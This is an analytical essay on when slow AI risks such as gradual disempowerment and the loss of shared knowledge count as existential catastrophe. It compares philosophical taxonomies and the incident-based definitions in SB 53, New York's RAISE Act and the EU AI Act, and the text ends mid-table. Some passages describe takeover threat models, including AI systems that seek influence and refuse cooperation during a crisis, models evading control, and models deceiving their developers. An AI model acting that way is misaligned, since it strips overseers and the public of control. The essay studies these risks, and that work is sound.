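# Defining the point of catastrophe for slow AI risks that have no single event

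## How influence and shared knowledge could be lost without a single failure

A slow-onset risk is one whose harm builds up over years rather than in a single event. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry about two losses of this kind. One is the loss of human influence, which is how much people's wishes and decisions change what institutions, economies and AI systems do. The other is the loss of epistemic health, which is a society's ability to form accurate shared beliefs and correct false ones. Either loss might go far enough to be an existential catastrophe, meaning the loss of all or most of the value or potential of humanity's future, whether or not people die out.

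Older accounts of AI disaster describe an event with a clear date, in which an AI system escapes control, seizes weapons or infrastructure, and kills or subdues people. Influence or shared knowledge could also be lost slowly, without any such event. Anyone writing a law or a forecasting question about that kind of loss has to set a threshold, which is a stated level of some quantity beyond which the loss counts as catastrophic. Where to set it depends on how the loss would happen, and the main accounts disagree about that.

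### Institutions that stop needing people

The subject's usual name comes from *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025). Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people control them openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also in large part because institutions depend on people. Firms need labour, states need taxes and some consent, and anyone producing culture needs an audience's attention, so an institution that neglects people badly enough loses something it cannot do without.

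AI weakens the need for people by offering a more competitive substitute in almost every role. Employers automate because machines do the job better or for less. Competitors that refuse on principle lose business, so over time most of the remaining employers are ones that automated. As paid work goes to machines, tax revenue comes increasingly from AI profits, and a government that relies on those profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented. The government also has new ways to shape what citizens read and believe, which makes it harder for them to organise. All of this could happen without any AI system seeking power or deceiving anyone, even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions will not be enough.

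Economic and political losses can reinforce each other, making it harder for voters to use the state to protect human jobs and incomes. Companies that gain from automation spend some of the gain on influencing policy and public opinion. Friendlier policy then lets them automate further, which gives them more money to spend on influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect the result to be effectively irreversible. They add that extinction could follow, since human flourishing takes up a large share of the world's resources and the institutions allocating those resources would have no strong reason to keep using them for people's sake. This argument rests entirely on reasoning about incentives. Each step is plausible on its own, but we should be a good deal less confident in the whole chain.

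Another stage may come before machines compete with people directly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people working alone will first lose ground to teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams produce work that reflects human values less faithfully than unassisted people would, but outcompete them by being faster, important work drifts away from what people value while humans still hold all the jobs, so counting lost jobs would not detect the change.

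Delegation, meaning handing an AI system a task or decision that people used to carry out, does not by itself disempower people. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break the process into stages: people transfer consequential authority to AI, their meaningful agency erodes, they lose the realistic means of restoring it, and the disempowerment then becomes permanent. People who have delegated a great deal may still hold real decision rights, have replacements available, and run institutions that can revise the arrangement. Each stage therefore needs its own evidence. For example, a figure showing that AI now makes most lending decisions would be evidence that people had transferred authority, but not that they were unable to take it back.

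### How shared knowledge could run down

A society could become worse at telling what is true through choices that each make sense to the person making them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a news organisation with a shrinking budget that turns to AI-written copy, a platform whose filter ends up rewarding content for looking trustworthy, and research institutions that use AI tools to write faster until fabricated citations begin to circulate. Verification stays technically possible, but it takes more effort than most people will make, and the checks people still do persuade fewer readers as trust in the checkers falls.

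*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how a community could lose shared knowledge even when AI gives good advice. In the model, a sound decision requires both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. People who make the effort to learn about their own circumstances also add a little to the general knowledge. The Stone Center's plain-language summary of the model, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), gives the example of a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug mainly to fix one system, then posts a write-up on a public forum that mostly helps strangers. If an AI agent supplies the fix directly, the engineer no longer has a reason to track down the bug, and the write-up doesn't get written.

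General knowledge also needs constant renewal, because diseases, markets and technologies change. Above a critical level of general knowledge, people find learning worthwhile, and their learning maintains that knowledge. Below that level, people have less incentive to learn, so general knowledge shrinks, which weakens the incentive further. General knowledge eventually vanishes, and even excellent personal advice becomes useless because nobody has the background to apply it. This can happen without any single failure, and decisions may well improve for a time.

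The model predicts collapse only if people cut their own learning sharply when AI advice gets better and the advice exceeds a certain accuracy. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) objects to popular retellings that present collapse as a mathematical certainty, because changing either condition lets the same equations yield capable AI alongside a thriving stock of knowledge. AI that contributes findings of its own also makes collapse less likely, though in the model the stock still shrinks unless that contribution is very large. The Stone Center cites falling human activity on Stack Overflow and Wikipedia as suggestive evidence, which seems a fair description. Unlike the other accounts, the model contains a definite critical level, but it gives no way to tell how near any real community is to it.

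*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) suggests that people who depend on AI agents to process information may be losing influence through that dependence. They would also be relying on the same agents to learn how much influence they still have.

### Small harms that end in a trigger

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a decisive hypothesis, in which catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event (as in the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of the word), with an accumulative one. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. A disturbance, perhaps a fault in one widely used model, spreads through connected systems. Feedback amplifies it, and at some critical level the whole system changes state. In one of her examples of such feedback,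 a government extends surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions weaken with each round.

She illustrates this with a thought experiment set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER", which stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth, and fabricated media have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Blackouts bring down already unstable markets, unrest follows, years of disinformation hinder any joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

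Although this account is gradual, it still ends in an event, and a historian could date the MISTER catastrophe to the day the grids failed. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe can run to completion while the grids still work and the economy grows. This difference matters for setting thresholds. For an accumulative collapse, the useful quantity is resilience, and the useful warning comes before the trigger. Gradual disempowerment may have no trigger for a warning to precede.

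Kasirzadeh lists what would go into setting a critical level (risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus, regular updating) but leaves its value to later work. Her case for irreversibility is weaker than her case for fragility. She answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how fast COVID-19 spread disruption. This supports the claim that a collapse would be global but does little to show that nobody could rebuild afterwards.

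### A failure that nobody agrees has happened

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the slow case years before either of these papers. The first half of *What failure looks like* (2019) attributes it to a gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that matter. Reported crime is easier to measure than actual safety, and profit is easier to measure than value to customers. Machine learning widens the gap because it is very good at achieving whatever goals people can measure. In Christiano's scenario, police forces reduce complaints by hiding failures. Investors own more and more on paper, while advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has an effect. For a while people notice these problems and fix the measures, but eventually the fixes become too complicated for human reasoning, and people hand that work to the same kind of system.

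Christiano writes that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure as this proceeds. For one thing, he says, people really are getting richer for a time. Populist movements sense that something is wrong but push in badly chosen directions, and a state that sharply slows the process falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people also disagree in good faith, because the forces at work look much like corporate lobbying, which societies have long lived with. The system is also optimising partly for looking prosperous, so the usual indicators would be the last to show a problem.

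The second half of *What failure looks like* has a more violent ending, in which AI systems that have come to seek influence stop cooperating during some crisis. In a quieter variant, military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored. Carl Shulman, replying in the discussion under the essay, doubted that the slow stage would last. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to undo the damage, and that if they had lost the power to do that, the situation would progress to a near-total loss of control. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had conceded that the slow stage might look brief to an onlooker. He had written about it anyway because it contains the last moments when anyone could have acted, and he thought the blame belongs there, before any robot army exists.

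### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts for modelling only the feedback that makes things worse. He finds a slide into catastrophe without meaningful opposition hard to believe, because real societies contain movements, strikes, backlash and open conflict. This is a little unfair, since both accounts mention resistance, but in both the resistance fails or backfires, and neither shows why it must. If Jedlička is right, influence could fall, recover and fall again, and a threshold based on a single bad reading would be triggered too often.

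The August 2025 essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* raises two further doubts. The first is that handing decisions to aligned AI might be good, given how selfish and incompetent human decision-makers can be, and could even increase people's effective control over their situation. The second is that societies might deal with the problems as they emerge, which assumes that they would notice in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues instead that, with military systems, control would decrease subtly and people might not detect the loss until they had already ceded authority. The first doubt is harder to dismiss, and because delegation might increase people's control, a threshold cannot just count delegated decisions.

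### Four dates

People arguing about when a slow catastrophe "happens" often confuse four dates. Onset is when the loss begins. The point of no return is when nobody can realistically prevent the bad outcome any longer, even if it has not yet happened. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo treats this as the date that matters for anyone hoping to prevent that outcome. Completion is when the loss has fully occurred. Recognition is when people generally accept that it has.

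| Date | In Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario | In Christiano's slow scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Late 2020s, with rapid and unmanaged deployment of AI | Hard to place; it resembles ordinary lobbying and mismanagement |
| Point of no return | At the latest the attack on the grids; probably earlier, once any large shock would do | When repairing the measures is beyond human reasoning |
| Completion | When recovery from the collapse fails | When people have no real ability to steer society |
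| Recognition | The crisis is plain within days, its permanence much later | Possibly never |

The date of recognition varies most. It could come before the point of no return, which is the hopeful case, or between that point and completion, when people can see what is coming but can no longer stop it. Onset is also hard to date, since a gradual loss of control may, as Kokotajlo allows, have started years ago.

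### What a threshold has to settle

Finding the levels beyond which human influence is critically compromised is one of the research priorities that Kulveit and colleagues set out, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that the concept still lacks a formal framework to define it. Anyone who wants a usable threshold before that work is done faces these decisions, roughly in this order:

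1. Say what is lost, and who loses it. Influence and epistemic health can fall at different rates, and one country can lose either while its neighbour does not.
2. Choose something observable to stand for it, and a baseline, the earlier state against which to measure the loss.
3. Set how much loss is catastrophic, as opposed to merely bad.
4. State what would make the loss permanent: how long it must last, and what cost or effort would still count as a realistic way back.
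5. Pick which of the four dates the threshold marks. A rule meant to prompt action has to fire before the point of no return, while a rule for historians can wait for completion.
6. Decide how to handle the blur. No single act of delegation may make a noticeable difference, and people's standards may shift as they get used to having less say.
7. Write the rule down, with the evidence it requires, the body that declares it met, and a procedure for withdrawing a declaration that turns out to be wrong.

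## Slow catastrophes in classifications of existential risk

Philosophers have sorted existential catastrophes into kinds since 2002. Their classifications have included slow catastrophes from the start, though not always in the same category. Anyone who wants to say when a decline in human influence or epistemic health has become a catastrophe first has to say which kind it would be, because the kind determines what they would have to show.

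### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

The earliest of these classifications is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risks* (2002) grades risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal harm kills its targets or cripples them permanently. Existential risks are both global and terminal. A worldwide recession is endurable, and so is a global dark age if it eventually ends. Neither scale depends on speed, so a slow catastrophe can be existential, but a slow decline that later reverses is not.

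Bostrom then divides existential risks into four classes. Three of the definitions refer to "posthumanity", a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and longer lives than people have now.

- **Bang:** intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether accidental or deliberate. Nuclear war, an engineered virus and a badly programmed superintelligence are among his examples.
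- **Crunch:** human life continues, but people never reach posthumanity. A society might collapse after using up the coal and oil that are easy to extract, or a world government might suppress technology and use surveillance to prevent revolt. He cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.
- **Shriek:** posthumanity arrives, but realises only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. For example, one human mind copied onto a computer might improve itself faster than anyone else and run the world to suit itself.
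- **Whimper:** a posthuman civilisation arises, then drifts slowly and irrevocably towards a state in which the things we value have vanished or survive only in tiny amounts.

Bostrom's classes don't quite form a scale from fast to slow, although their names suggest one. The names come partly from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper". A crunch can happen at any speed. Bostrom lists runaway global warming as a bang, although the feedback behind it could take a long time to play out. He calls conquest by aliens a whimper only because a civilisation spread over many galaxies would take so long to conquer.

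### How a whimper would unfold

Of the whimpers, Bostrom worries most about one caused by competition. Human evolution is slow because a generation takes at least about fifteen years. Machine intelligences and uploaded minds could copy themselves almost instantly, and could redesign themselves before a rival outcompeted them, so selection among them would be fast. It would favour the most productive over those Bostrom calls "hobbyists", who spend some of their resources on unproductive things they value. Play evolved in primates because it was useful, but the useful activities of the future may not be ones we would care about, and may not involve any consciousness.

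Hobbyists could lose out in two ways. If property rights hold almost perfectly, they keep what they own, but their share of total wealth shrinks. If property rights are weaker, more efficient rivals displace them and they die out. As a made-up example of the first case, suppose the two groups start with equal wealth, and the hobbyists' wealth grows by 2% a year while their rivals' grows by 3%. The hobbyists hold about 27% of the total after a century and about 5% after three centuries, even though their own wealth has grown every year and is some 380 times what it was at the start. Bostrom says that a shrinking share may or may not amount to a whimper, depending on how much potential is wasted as the other types come to dominate, but he doesn't say how much waste would qualify.

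A society could tax the non-hobbyists to keep hobbyists competitive, but any society that did not would outgrow those that did. Bostrom therefore thinks the only way to prevent this may be a "singleton", a single independent decision-maker at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government. He offers the argument as a suggestive story, not a proof. It resembles the argument about employers in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, except that Bostrom's competitors are already posthuman.

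His remark about timing matters more for setting thresholds than the mechanism does. A whimper might take ages to finish, yet near-term choices may decide whether civilisation gets onto a track that inevitably leads there. Once the competition has begun, stopping it could be impossible, and the only workable protection might be to prevent it from starting. The point of no return would then be near the start of the process. A rule triggered by a visible loss of value would therefore apply too late, by almost the entire length of the process.

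### Bostrom's second scheme

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom dropped the four names and sorted catastrophes by how far humanity gets towards technological maturity, when productivity and control over nature are close to the highest feasible level. Human extinction means people die out before reaching maturity. Permanent stagnation means they survive but never reach it, because civilisation collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or plateaus far below that level. Flawed realisation means humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. Subsequent ruination means humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later developments ruin them.

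None of these classes is defined by slowness, and slow cases now fall into several of them. Most of the old competitive whimper went into ephemeral realisation, a subclass of flawed realisation in which a good beginning contains faults that doom it to degenerate. Bostrom lists competition among machine intelligences as one cause. If the beginning was sound and the decline came later, the case is subsequent ruination. Bostrom thinks we can ignore this class in practice, because people alive now can affect that period only by reaching it in good shape. Plateauing and unconsummated realisation could also be gradual. Unconsummated realisation is the other subclass of flawed realisation, in which humanity has mature technology but never puts it to good use, for instance because machines without consciousness have replaced people.

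This classification is tidier than the 2002 version, whose classes mixed speed with outcome, but it is harder to apply while events are under way. Someone living in an economy run by AI would have no good way of knowing whether technology was near its ceiling, and so could not tell stagnation from flawed realisation.

### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He classifies catastrophes by the kind of bad future they make permanent: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). Like Bostrom, he excludes new dark ages from which humanity eventually recovers. His classes are practical because they require no judgement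 about posthumanity or technological ceilings.

Ord subdivides dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. According to a summary on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most people want a desired one. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a familiar example of the enforced kind. Slow losses to AI would more often belong to the other two. An undesired dystopia could result from companies and states being caught in a competition that each would like to leave but none can leave alone, and a desired one from a population gladly handing over its decisions.

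Ord gives three examples of desired dystopias: a world that never recognises some serious form of harm and so continues it, a world permanently committed to one fundamentalist religion, and a world in which people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising how much less valuable the machines are. The first is a failure of epistemic health, and such a world could look orderly from inside. If desired dystopias are possible, a survey showing that people are content with AI rule would not settle whether a catastrophe had occurred. Anyone declaring a catastrophe would also have to tell a contented majority that it is wrong about its own situation.

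### Whether a catastrophe has to be an event

In a passage that Kasirzadeh attributes to Ord's essay for the United Nations' 2020 *Human Development Report*, Ord says he uses "catastrophe" in its usual sense of "a single decisive event", which excludes a combination of events that is merely bad in sum. He says a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Definitions of existential catastrophe commonly refer to an event, including the EA Forum's reference entry and the first candidate definition in Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, which begins with "an event".

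Ord nevertheless counts cases that hardly look like events. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a 2020 post, collects several of them from *The Precipice*. Ord's main concern about climate change is that people now could make a disaster after this century almost certain, in which case the existential catastrophe could still be happening now. Likewise, his probability estimates for the next hundred years give the chance that the point of no return falls within the century, even if the effects come later. If humanity's potential greatly exceeds what it has achieved so far, even freezing the world in its present state would count. He compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child. The child doesn't suffer immediately, but the choice may already have fixed a catastrophic outcome.

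Most of the conflict disappears if "decisive" means that the event settles the outcome, even if it is slow or unnoticed. In the climate case, the decisive event is then passing the point of no return, and the flooding and famine come later. This would also explain why Ord wants a single moment. If humanity can lose its potential only once, it makes sense to ask how likely that is to happen in a given century.

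Some of the conflict remains if the chance of ever restoring human influence falls gradually, say from 90% to 80% to 70% and so on over several decades, because no single step settles the outcome. Ord's analogy avoids this problem by having the parents make a choice, but a child can also end up uneducated by missing one school term after another without anybody deciding anything. A rule could reasonably define the decisive event as the chance of recovery falling below a chosen level, say 5%, but the date would then depend on the chosen level and not on anything special about that day.

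Kasirzadeh objects that the conventional view, which she takes Ord to represent, overlooks catastrophes that build up from smaller harms. Her objection is fairer to the quoted passage than to Ord's position as a whole. She treats a decisive event as an abrupt one, though Ord said in that passage only that it must be decisive. She acknowledges in a footnote that he describes climate change as a gradual process made up of many people's small choices, but adds that nobody had made this point about existential risk from AI. Convergence Analysis had made a similar point in 2020, citing Christiano's *What failure looks like* as a case that would count. Kasirzadeh's own account also ends with a triggering event, so she and Ord disagree more about what causes the catastrophe than about whether it can be dated.

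Convergence Analysis goes further than either of them, arguing that the term should cover scenarios with no obvious catastrophe, since humanity could, at least in theory, lose its potential slowly or without anyone noticing. This seems the better reading, because Ord's definition depends only on whether the potential has gone. Not every slow decline qualifies, however, because the post requires the loss of the vast majority of humanity's potential. Ord leaves the exact level vague, though he includes cases where some remote chance of recovery remains. The post proposes calling smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes", and stresses that they may still be important. It also distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well.

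### Three AI cases

How a slow catastrophe is classified depends heavily on the scheme used, as three possible futures show. In the first, AI systems run the economy and the government, people live comfortably, and society has permanently stopped developing. In the second, competition among AI-run organisations gradually removes the things people value that the organisations don't need to compete. In the third, societies weaken for decades until a shock makes them collapse, as in Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario.

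| Case | Bostrom in 2002 | Bostrom in 2013 | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable dependency | Crunch; shriek if the AI civilisation counts as posthuman | Permanent stagnation; flawed realisation if technology is near its ceiling | Desired dystopia, if most people want it and little potential remains |
| Values lost through competition | Whimper, if the civilisation is already posthuman | Usually flawed realisation; subsequent ruination if the start was sound; extinction if people die out before maturity | Undesired dystopia; extinction if people die out |
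| Collapse after long weakening | Bang if everyone dies; crunch if survivors never reach posthumanity | Extinction, or permanent stagnation | Extinction, or unrecoverable collapse |

The schemes differ least on the collapse. All of them classify it by what is left afterwards, so their descriptions omit the decades of weakening. None counts it as existential if the survivors eventually rebuild and flourish, however many people died.

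Comfortable dependency is much harder to classify. In Ord's terms, it is an existential catastrophe only if it is permanent and the comfort is a small fraction of what humanity could have had, which depends on how much potential one thinks there was. If people could take back control but never bother to, they have kept their potential without using it, so on Convergence Analysis's distinction no existential catastrophe has happened, however long the dependency lasts.

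On a strict reading, the 2002 classes can leave out a slow extinction caused by competition. Suppose people dwindle over several centuries because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy, and suppose the machines do not count as intelligent life. This would fit none of the three classes, because a bang has to be fairly sudden, a crunch leaves people alive, and a whimper begins from a posthuman civilisation. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of human fertility, but only among the possible bangs he left out as too unlikely. The 2013 scheme and Ord's both have an extinction category that would clearly include the competition case.

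If the machines do count, the definitions differ on whose future matters. Bostrom's definitions concern "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI systems, so a flourishing machine civilisation that had displaced people might not be a catastrophe under them. Ord's definition concerns humanity, so the answer depends on whether the machines are humanity's heirs. Kasirzadeh chooses "humanity" for the practical reason that the literature and public debate on AI risk mostly concern people. Anyone setting a threshold for human influence has to make the same choice openly, because people would have lost their say in either case.

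## Why rules built around incidents do not register slow losses

Legislators have so far avoided the question of whose future matters, because their laws on catastrophic AI risk define catastrophe with a single-incident rule, which counts harm only if it arises from one identifiable incident. California, New York and Illinois now have such laws for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and all three use nearly the same definition. A slow loss of human influence fails to meet several parts of this definition, so legislators would have to change more than one phrase to cover it.

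### A slow loss under California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, and requires the large ones to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, "arising from a single incident". In that incident the model must also do one of three things:

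- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Suppose that over fifteen years, banks, welfare offices, employers and newsrooms in California hand most of their decisions to AI systems from several companies. Every system does what its owner asked and nobody is hurt. By the end, residents can no longer get a decision changed by complaining, voting or taking their business elsewhere. Here is how that would fare under each part of the definition:

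1. **Foreseeable and material risk.** This part is probably satisfied, since researchers have published warnings about exactly this.
2. **Material contribution by a developer.** This might be satisfied too, because the developer need not be the only cause, or even the main one. However, the law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so decisions handed to smaller models would not count.
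3. **Deaths, injuries or property.** The case fails here. The law counts intangible property, but having a say in how institutions treat you is hardly property of any kind.
4. **A single incident.** It fails again, since there are millions of small decisions and no incident.
5. **Listed conduct.** It fails a third time. Refusing someone a loan under a contract with a bank is not a crime, and a system that does what the bank wants has not evaded anyone's control.
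6. **Exclusions.** The law leaves out risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so any part of the loss that came from federal agencies replacing their officials would not count even if the rest did.

Deleting the words about a single incident would therefore not make the law cover this case unless legislators also added a new kind of harm and a new kind of conduct. They do not seem to have left these out by accident, because the law's opening findings list the dangers they had in mind, which are AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. In the operative clauses, "loss of control" refers to a model escaping the people running it, not to a loss of human influence.

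### A thousand losses of $5 million

The rule can also miss the kind of harm it was written for, if the harm comes in small amounts. Suppose that over three years, frontier models acting without supervision trick 1,000 companies into sending them $5 million each, in separate thefts. This is theft by false pretence, which is on the list. The total is $5 billion, five times the $1 billion legal threshold, but each theft is only 0.5% of the threshold, so none meets the test. A single theft of $1.1 billion would meet it, although the harm would be less than a quarter as large.

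A state lawyer could argue that these laws still cover the thefts. Neither SB 53 nor New York's law defines the word "incident" on its own, so thefts all caused by one faulty software update might count as a single incident. The definition also concerns risk rather than harm already done, and a model that has stolen $5 million a thousand times might foreseeably steal $1 billion at once. Each theft would be illegal under ordinary law anyway. The gap is therefore smaller in practice than the arithmetic implies. But none of this applies to a loss of influence, which has no dollar value and in which each step is lawful.

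### Other parts of the law that use the definition

The reporting rules in SB 53 depend partly on the definition of catastrophic risk. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. One kind of critical safety incident is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The others all involve death, bodily injury or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. Members of the public can also file reports, but the form must include the date of the incident. Someone reporting a slow loss would have to choose the date of its onset, its point of no return or its completion, and might not know any of these dates.

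SB 53's whistleblower protections have a similar limit. They cover safety staff who disclose that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. An employee who disclosed evidence that city officials could no longer overrule the company's product would not be protected on that ground, though other protections might apply.

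The California Legislature also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to some of the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The review covers "frontier model" and the two classes of developer, but not "catastrophic risk". It could therefore change who has to follow the law without anyone reconsidering what counts as a catastrophe.

SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk has one advantage for people worried about slow losses. The law stops cities and counties from making their own rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, but it doesn't count slow losses as catastrophic risks, so a city could argue that it is still free to regulate them.

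### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's governor signed the amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its definition of catastrophic risk is the same as California's. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, notes that the amendment removed wording that required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's actions to be a "substantial factor" in it. Removing these requirements makes it easier to connect a developer to a harm with many causes, but only after an incident has occurred.

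Two other provisions of New York's law matter for slow losses. From 2028, a state office must publish a yearly report that can recommend changes to any part of the law, including its definition of catastrophe. California's review does not cover that definition. New York's law also lets a large developer argue that another "person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. A developer could almost always use this defence for a slow loss, and it would usually be partly true.

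Illinois followed in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) points out that the state goes further than the other two by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year. However, the law keeps the single-incident wording, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definition as virtually identical to the others. The audits will not reveal slow losses, because the plans being audited don't have to address them.

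The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, repeats the test of 50 people or $1 billion in a single incident. It is broader than the state laws in that it treats losing control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is injured. It would also let the federal government restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as one that is present or impending. A loss already under way could arguably count as present, so the main obstacle is again the definition of catastrophic risk.

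The July bill also contains a cost-benefit test that would work against anyone worried about slow losses. It treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a bank replaced its loan officers with a model, the money it saved would presumably count as a benefit, but its customers' loss of a person to appeal to would not count as a catastrophic risk. A model could therefore do better on this test the more work people delegated to it.

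Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and by early December 2026 it had two rivals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three bills would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so the regulator would not need to wait for an incident. But a regulator judging one model at a time would see little of a loss that comes from many firms using many models. For the SAFE AI Act, Jacobs describes emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A slow loss might well be serious, but it would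 not be immediate for most of its course.

### European and international definitions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has one definition that depends on an event and another that does not. The event-based one, "serious incident", means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. It is much broader than the American definitions, since one victim is enough and the harm can be to someone's rights, but something must still have gone wrong with a particular system.

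The same Act's definition of "systemic risk" has no such condition. It covers risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models that significantly affect the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread widely along the chain of companies using the models. A gradual loss of influence could fit that description. The voluntary Code of Practice published in 2025, which developers can follow to show compliance, lists difficulty of reversal and speed among the features that help to make a risk systemic. A slow, permanent loss has only the first of these two.

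The Code names four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; and harmful manipulation, which bears on epistemic health. Gradual disempowerment is not one of the four, so developers would assess it only if they themselves identified it as a further risk to society. Each developer assesses its own models. Neither the Act nor the Code sets a level at which harm to society becomes a catastrophe.

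The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has the loosest wording. Its 2024 definition of an AI incident covers an event, circumstance or series of events in which one or more AI systems directly or indirectly lead to harm, including human rights violations and harm to communities. The thousand thefts could count as one incident under this definition, and perhaps so could the fifteen years of delegation in California. But the definition imposes no duties, because it exists to help governments collect comparable data. The OECD's monitor finds incidents by searching news reports, so it is unlikely to include a loss that never makes the news.

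### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers' safety frameworks mostly set thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework focuses on capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must be either instantaneous or impossible to remedy, so a slow loss could meet this condition if it is permanent. But OpenAI must also be able to measure the danger by testing the model's capabilities, which is a harder condition for a slow loss to meet.

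A test of one model cannot show how much a society has delegated to AI. A town could hand some of its planning decisions to a mediocre model that is below every threshold, and hand over more each year even if the model never improves. Google DeepMind came closer to covering a social harm in September 2025, when it added a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour on a large scale. That threshold could matter for epistemic health, but a society can also lose shared knowledge through AI advice that is honest and accurate, as in the theoretical model by Acemoglu and colleagues.

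SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of harm from a single incident. Developers may add thresholds for slower harms, but the law gives them no reason to.

### Four separate obstacles

A slow loss of influence falls outside these rules for four reasons. These are easy to confuse because they usually occur together, but in other cases some occur without the others.

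- **No incident.** The thousand thefts have identifiable victims, a dollar value and, in each case, a model that did it. Only a single large incident is missing.
- **No single responsible model.** If trading systems from twenty companies react to each other and crash a market, there is one incident with countable losses, but perhaps no model that did anything wrong.
- **No countable victims.** Suppose one update to a popular assistant makes 100 million people slightly worse at spotting false claims. There is a date and a model, but nobody can point to the people who were seriously harmed.
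- **No agreed unit of harm.** Even with a complete list of the people affected by that update, there would be no accepted way to add up their losses.

| Rule | Needs an incident? | Can count harm without deaths, injuries or damage? | Can count many models together? | States how much harm is enough? |
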